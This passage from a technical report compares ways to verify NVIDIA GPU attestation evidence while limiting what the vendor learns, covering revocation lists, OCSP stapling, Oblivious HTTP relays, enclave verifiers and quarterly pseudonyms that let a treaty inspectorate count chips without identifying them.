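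Apple responded within days that it had stopped logging IP addresses from these checks, and that the checks had never included the user's Apple ID or the device's identity. In the same statement, reproduced in the Virginia Department of Health's *macOS Safely Open Apps on your Mac Quick Guide* (2022), Apple also promised to add an encrypted protocol, protection against server failures and a way for users to opt out within a year. Apple still says in *Safely open apps on your Mac* that it doesn't log the addresses.

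Encryption hides the queries from eavesdroppers but not from Apple, and users can't check what Apple logs. The Mac queries also revealed less than NVIDIA's, because a developer's certificate is the same on every Mac that runs the developer's apps, whereas a GPU's identity certificate belongs to one chip.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each query showed Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Let's Encrypt had a policy of not keeping this information, but decided that the policy was not enough, because it might keep the information by accident or a government might compel it to. Both risks apply to NVIDIA, which says that it does collect addresses and certificates.

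The service was also expensive to run. Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion queries a month at the service's peak in 2025. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, and Aas writes that the lists do not have the same privacy problem.

Google's certificate authority postponed the shutdown of its OCSP service to 1 May 2026 after some users asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, warned people who used its certificates outside browsers, for example in private networks, to make sure their software would still work. If NVIDIA dropped OCSP, its customers would have to make similar checks, because its verifiers are designed to query an OCSP service.

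### Lists instead of queries

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file listing the certificates an issuer has revoked. A customer downloads the whole file and searches it on their own machine, so the issuer sees the download but can't tell which certificates the customer looked up. Intel and AMD already publish such lists for their processors.

A list of revoked GPU certificates would probably be small. If NVIDIA had revoked 100,000 and each entry took about 40 bytes, the file would be about 4 megabytes, which a data centre could easily download every hour. NVIDIA would have to accept that anyone could see how many certificates it had revoked.

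NVIDIA already uses revocation lists for at least one product. According to an IETF wiki page, the certificate that signs the reference values for one of its network cards gives the addresses of both a revocation list and the OCSP service. For the GPUs' own certificates, NVIDIA documents only individual queries, which it has answered for the H100 since July 2023. It could probably add a list for GPUs with little new technology.

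Customers can already download reference values in bulk. One request to NVIDIA's RIM service returns the identifiers of every file in its catalogue. A customer could then fetch all the files, including those for products it doesn't own, so that NVIDIA couldn't tell which versions the customer was running. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows customers sending an API key with each request, but NVIDIA would learn from the key only that the account had downloaded the whole catalogue.

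NVIDIA presents central hosting as a security benefit because it keeps the reference values off customers' systems, which an intruder may have compromised. However, NVIDIA also signs the files, and explains in its instructions for networking products how to check the signatures against public certificates. This check works on a copy from any source. An intruder could not alter a stored file without invalidating its signature, but could stop the customer from receiving a newer one.

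A customer who stores both kinds of data and runs the verifier doesn't have to trust anyone new. The main drawback is the labour of maintaining the server, refreshing the data and noticing when a download fails. If the operator stores the data and runs the verifier for its customers, they have to trust the results it reports, as they do when an operator runs the verifier for Intel's DCAP.

### What NVIDIA supports now

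NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of its Attestation SDK, a software kit for building verifiers, in January 2026. A command-line tool built on the kit, nvattest, verifies evidence locally by default, according to NVIDIA. Customers can also set the addresses of the reference-value and revocation servers it uses, so they could point it at a server on their own premises. The kit can read reference values from a local folder, according to NVIDIA's *RIM Store*. A deployment template in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a local cache instead of a connection to NVIDIA's server.

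Revocation is harder to handle locally, because a local server must first get the revocation status of GPU certificates from NVIDIA. If an operator with 10,000 chips used the public OCSP service to fill the server's cache, it would reveal all 10,000 certificates each time. NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't specify whether the company supplies Trust Outpost, its on-premises product, with the status of every chip it has made or only of those at the site.

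NVIDIA describes these products' dependence on the network inconsistently. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates Trust Outpost's dependence as "Low", but an October 2025 copy rates it as "None". NVIDIA rates the local verifier's dependence as "Medium" but also advertises "zero network dependencies after setup". In its standard form, the local verifier's check can fail at a site with no outside connection because the revocation query times out.

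Attestation reports from AMD's processors can be checked fully offline. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, describes the steps. The customer generates a file on the isolated machine that identifies the certificates needed, uses a connected machine to fetch them from AMD, and copies them back. Anjuna's verifier then checks every report against a stored copy of AMD's revocation list.

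### Attaching the answer to the evidence

Some websites avoid the privacy problem without a list by using OCSP stapling. The website requests the status of its own certificate and sends the signed response to each visitor, so the visitor's browser doesn't need to contact the issuer. CryptoHack notes that this wouldn't have made sense for Mac apps. It could work for AI chips, because the server that houses a chip can request the status of the chip's certificate and attach the response to the evidence.

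NVIDIA would then receive the query from the operator and would not learn who was relying on the attestation, or how often. This could keep a treaty inspectorate's plans secret. If an operator fetched answers for all 10,000 of its chips every morning, NVIDIA couldn't tell which 300 the inspectors were about to check. An inspectorate could also hide its selection without the operator's help by querying all 10,000 certificates itself.

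In exchange, NVIDIA would receive a complete daily list of the operator's chips. Attached answers therefore protect relying parties but do little for operators, while a full revocation list protects both.

NVIDIA signs each revocation answer, so nobody has to trust the operator's word, but the operator could still attach an old answer. Intel's published sample token contains a claim showing that the revocation answer included the same nonce as the query, which proves that the answer was new. An answer fetched in advance can't pass this check if the relying party chooses the nonce later. To accept such an answer, the relying party would have to drop the check and rely on the answer's expiry time, which is 24 hours in NVIDIA's published example.

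### How much does stale revocation data matter?

Suppose a thief extracts the attestation key from an H100 and NVIDIA revokes the certificate. A verifier that downloads a revocation list once a week will keep accepting the key until its next download, up to seven days later and three and a half on average. During that time, the thief could use software to answer challenges for a chip that isn't there.

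The caching function in NVIDIA's kit limits this period. According to NVIDIA, it discards an answer when the next update is due, even if the customer has set it to store answers for longer. With answers like the one in NVIDIA's example, the delay would be at most a day, but a site cut off from the Internet might refresh its data only once a month.

Missed revocations do more harm with chips than with websites, because chip certificates can last much longer. When Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service, its certificates lasted at most 90 days, so a stolen key would soon have stopped working even if nobody had checked for revocation. In Intel's sample token, the GPUs' certificates expire on 31 December 9999. A verifier that misses the revocation of such a certificate could accept the stolen key for as long as anyone uses that generation of chip.

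A live query still can't expose a theft that NVIDIA hasn't discovered. If NVIDIA took 90 days to find out that someone had stolen a key, verifiers with live access would accept the key for 90 days, and those with a weekly list would accept it for an average of 93.5 days, about 4% longer. The weekly list's delay would matter much more if the owner reported the theft within an hour.

The harm also depends on what the relying party does with the result. A hospital that has released patient records to a fake GPU can't get them back, so it has good reason to insist on recent data. An inspectorate accounting for compute can often tolerate a week's delay, because it can keep the evidence and check it again when the next list arrives. If the new list contains a certificate that the inspectorate accepted last week, it can correct its count and ask the operator for an explanation.

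An inspectorate that accepts stored data should refuse lists older than an agreed limit, or a dishonest operator could use an old list indefinitely. A short limit is also risky, as Apple's 2020 failure illustrates, because every chip would fail the check if the vendor's server went down for longer than the limit. A vendor, or a government with power over it, could also deliberately make a foreign site's chips fail by refusing to issue new lists to the site.

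### Separating the sender from the request

Oblivious HTTP, which the IETF published in January 2024 as RFC 9458, hides the sender's address from the company that answers a request. It needs a relay run by a separate organisation. Applied to attestation, it would work like this:

1. The customer's software encrypts the request with a public key belonging to the vendor's service.
2. The software sends it to the relay, which learns the customer's address and the size of the request but can't read it.
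3. The relay forwards the request from its own address. The service decrypts it and returns an encrypted answer through the relay.

An ordinary proxy can also hide a customer's address, but the service can still link requests sent over the same connection. Oblivious HTTP keeps each request separate. If the customer sent one GPU's evidence at a time and the relay mixed the requests with other customers' traffic, NVIDIA would find it harder to work out which eight GPUs shared a machine.

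This arrangement hides much less for chips than for people. A website's name doesn't identify the person visiting it, but an attestation request contains the chip's certificate, and NVIDIA may know from its sales records who bought that chip. NVIDIA would no longer learn the network address, so it would have less evidence of where the chip was or whether it had changed hands. It could still guess that an inspection was coming if 300 requests on one day all concerned chips sold to a site in Texas.

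Customers would also have to leave out their API keys and accept that NVIDIA may slow down their requests. They would have to trust the relay and the vendor not to combine their records. If both companies were American, a US court could order both to hand over their records, so foreign customers would probably want a relay in another country.

A relay would also lengthen the network delays used to check a chip's location, so the verifier would have to measure them over a separate connection. No chip maker has documented support for Oblivious HTTP in its attestation service.

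### A verifier that can't keep records

NVIDIA already runs NRAS in an enclave, but customers can't use this to confirm that the company discards their chips' identifiers. To prove that it discards them, a vendor would have to publish the verifier's code for outside engineers to confirm that it keeps no records, and let customers encrypt their evidence so that only the enclave could read it. The enclave would return the result and delete the evidence.

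The vendor could still record the time, address and size of each request. The customer could pad every request to the size of an eight-GPU request, so that the vendor couldn't use the size to estimate the number of GPUs. A relay could hide the address.

The customer would have to trust the engineers who read the code and the company that made the enclave's processor. A foreign government might gain little by trusting Intel, AMD or AWS instead of NVIDIA, since all four are American. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves on machines they could physically access, so the verifier would be safer in a building that the vendor didn't control. Every update to the code also changes the measurement, so someone has to read each new version before customers can rely on it.

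### Counting chips without identifying them

Hiding device identifiers makes it harder to count chips. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 chips but secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. It could make 100 of the remaining chips attest twice. If the signatures were fully anonymous, as in the unlinkable mode of Intel's old EPID scheme, the inspectorate would receive 10,000 valid signatures and conclude that every chip was present. The inspectorate could challenge all the chips at once, but this would help only if the deadline were too short for a chip to sign twice.

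The inspectorate therefore needs to recognise a chip that it has already counted, but it doesn't need to identify the chip or recognise it for ever. EPID's linkable mode comes close to this by giving each chip a pseudonym (K = B^f) that depends on the chip's secret f and on a base B derived from the verifier's name. For a treaty, the base could depend on the treaty's name and the reporting period, such as the first quarter of 2027. A chip would then have the same pseudonym throughout that quarter and a different one in the next. A customer checking the same chip for other purposes would use another base, so the customer and the inspectorate couldn't match their records.

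The arithmetic can be shown with three chips and very small numbers. After each calculation, the chip divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. The base is 2 in the first quarter and 8 in the second:

| Chip | Secret f | Pseudonym in first quarter | Pseudonym in second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2^3 = 8 | 8^3 = 512, remainder 6 |
| B | 5 | 2^5 = 32, remainder 9 | 8^5 = 32,768, remainder 16 |
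| C | 7 | 2^7 = 128, remainder 13 | 8^7 = 2,097,152, remainder 12 |

Suppose the operator declares four chips in the first quarter and presents chip B twice to reach that number. The inspectorate receives the pseudonyms 8, 9, 13 and 9. All four signatures are valid, but there are only three different pseudonyms, so it counts three chips. In the second quarter it receives 6, 16 and 12, and can't match these to the first-quarter pseudonyms. With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trying every possibility. A real scheme would use numbers too large for that, and would include EPID's proof that each chip had used its certified secret.

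In the larger case, the inspectorate would receive 10,000 signatures but only 9,900 distinct pseudonyms, and would know that 100 chips were missing. All parties would have to use the same base, because if each country had its own, an operator could lend chips across a border to cover for missing ones, and neither country's count would show it.

The scheme still reveals the total number of chips in each period. If the total rises from 10,000 to 12,000, the inspectorate knows that the operator has at least 2,000 new chips, but not whether the operator also replaced some of the old ones. If the inspectorate records where it collected each signature, it also learns how many chips are at each site.

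An operator could exploit that gap to hide chips. Suppose it has 11,000 chips but has declared 10,000. It could present 10,000 in the first quarter and a partly different 10,000 in the second. With permanent identifiers, an inspectorate might notice over a year that it had seen 11,000 different chips, although repairs could explain some of the difference. If the chips had new pseudonyms each quarter, the inspectorate would count only 10,000 each time. Changing the pseudonyms less often would make this trick easier to detect but would also let the inspectorate follow individual chips for longer.

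Firmware updates must also leave a chip's pseudonyms unchanged. If each update gave the chip a new secret, an operator could update it halfway through the quarter and present it again as a new chip. As in EPID, the vendor must not know the secrets, or it could identify the chips on any list of pseudonyms it obtained.

NVIDIA's current chips don't support this kind of signature. Adding it would require new firmware, possibly new hardware, and a procedure for issuing the secrets.

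An inspectorate could get a similar result from today's chips by creating the pseudonyms itself. Its verifier would receive the real certificate, check it, and combine the serial number with a secret key in a keyed hash:

pseudonym = HMAC(quarterly key, serial number)

It would then store the pseudonym and delete the certificate. At the end of the quarter it would also delete the secret key, after which nobody could work out which chip a pseudonym belonged to. The hash needs a secret key. Without one, NVIDIA could hash every serial number it has issued and look for matches. The serial number should come from the Device Identity Certificate, so that a firmware update doesn't give the chip a second pseudonym.

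This version requires the parties to trust the inspectorate, which could copy the serial numbers before deleting them. The inspectorate could reassure them by running the verifier in an enclave with published code. The parties could also split the quarterly key among themselves, so that none of them could calculate a pseudonym alone.

### A verifier run by an inspectorate or by the parties

An international body could check evidence with stored reference values and a full revocation list, and the only thing NVIDIA would learn is when the body downloaded new data. Much of the software already exists. Trustee is open source, and according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, it can run on an ordinary Linux server without a GPU and keeps reference values in a separate component. The body would have to change the setting that sends GPU evidence to NRAS.

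NVIDIA's nvattest can also collect evidence in one place and check it in another. Inspectors could bring their own nonces to a data centre, save the chips' evidence to a file, and check it later at their headquarters. The evidence wouldn't have to pass through the vendor or the public Internet. Checking for revoked certificates would be the weak point, because the inspectorate would have to query certificates one at a time until NVIDIA supplied a full list.

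The parties would have to trust the inspectorate's staff and security. If it stored device identifiers for every country, it would be an attractive target for intelligence agencies, and a single breach could expose all the parties. Using pseudonyms for the devices would reduce the damage.

The parties could instead each run their own verifier on the same evidence. If the United States and China both checked every chip, neither could misreport a result without the other noticing. But each government would then receive the other's certificates directly, and so learn more than the US government would learn from NVIDIA about operators that don't use NVIDIA's service. A joint verifier that showed governments only pseudonyms or totals would prevent this, but the two sides would have to agree on its hardware, its code and who guards it.

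Both arrangements still require the inspectorate to trust NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA could sign reference values for firmware with a hidden flaw, or leave a stolen certificate off the revocation list. With bulk files, the inspectorate could compare its copy with those that other customers receive, so NVIDIA could not easily give false data to the inspectorate alone.

### The designs applied to 10,000 chips

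The table shows what NVIDIA would learn about the invented operator with 10,000 chips under each design, leaving aside anything it already knows.

| Design | Number of chips | Chip identities | Timing | Requester | Location | Available for NVIDIA's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service (NRAS) | Yes | Yes | Every attestation | Address, and account if the request has an API key | Network address only | Yes |
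| Local verifier with revocation queries | Yes | Yes | About one query per chip per day, with caching | Address, and account if the query has an API key | Network address only | Yes |
| Local verifier with bulk reference values and a full revocation list | No | No | Downloads only | Whoever downloads the files | Address of the downloading machine | Partly; NVIDIA documents no full list for GPUs |
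| Revocation answers attached to evidence | Yes | Yes | Daily queries, not attestations | Operator, but not the relying party | Network address only | No documented feature |
| NRAS through an Oblivious HTTP relay | Only if sales records link the chips to the operator | Yes | Yes, unless the relay delays requests | No | No | No |
| Enclave verifier that keeps no records | Estimate from the size of requests, without padding | No | Every request | Yes | Network address only | No |
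| Unlinkable group signatures, checked by the vendor | No, only the number of attestations | No | Every attestation | Yes | Network address only | No |
| International verifier with bulk data, with or without pseudonyms | No | No | Downloads only | The international body | No | Software exists, but not the body or a full revocation list |

Bulk data gives an operator the most privacy and requires the least new technology. It still needs a revocation list for GPU certificates, which NVIDIA could publish without changing its chips. The relay and the enclave are better for customers who can't run a verifier or who want NVIDIA to do the checking.

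None of these designs affects what NVIDIA knows from making and selling the chips. It issued all 10,000 certificates, and if it sold the chips directly to the operator, it may know which ones went where. If a server manufacturer bought them first, NVIDIA's records may end there, although it could ask the manufacturer. But the designs can stop NVIDIA from keeping those records up to date. If the operator resold 1,000 chips and another 500 failed over the next three years, NVIDIA's sales records would still show 10,000.

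The designs also don't help a cloud provider that has to run Fleet Intelligence. The provider could check every attestation locally for its customers, but by default the product would still send evidence from each supported GPU to NVIDIA once a day.
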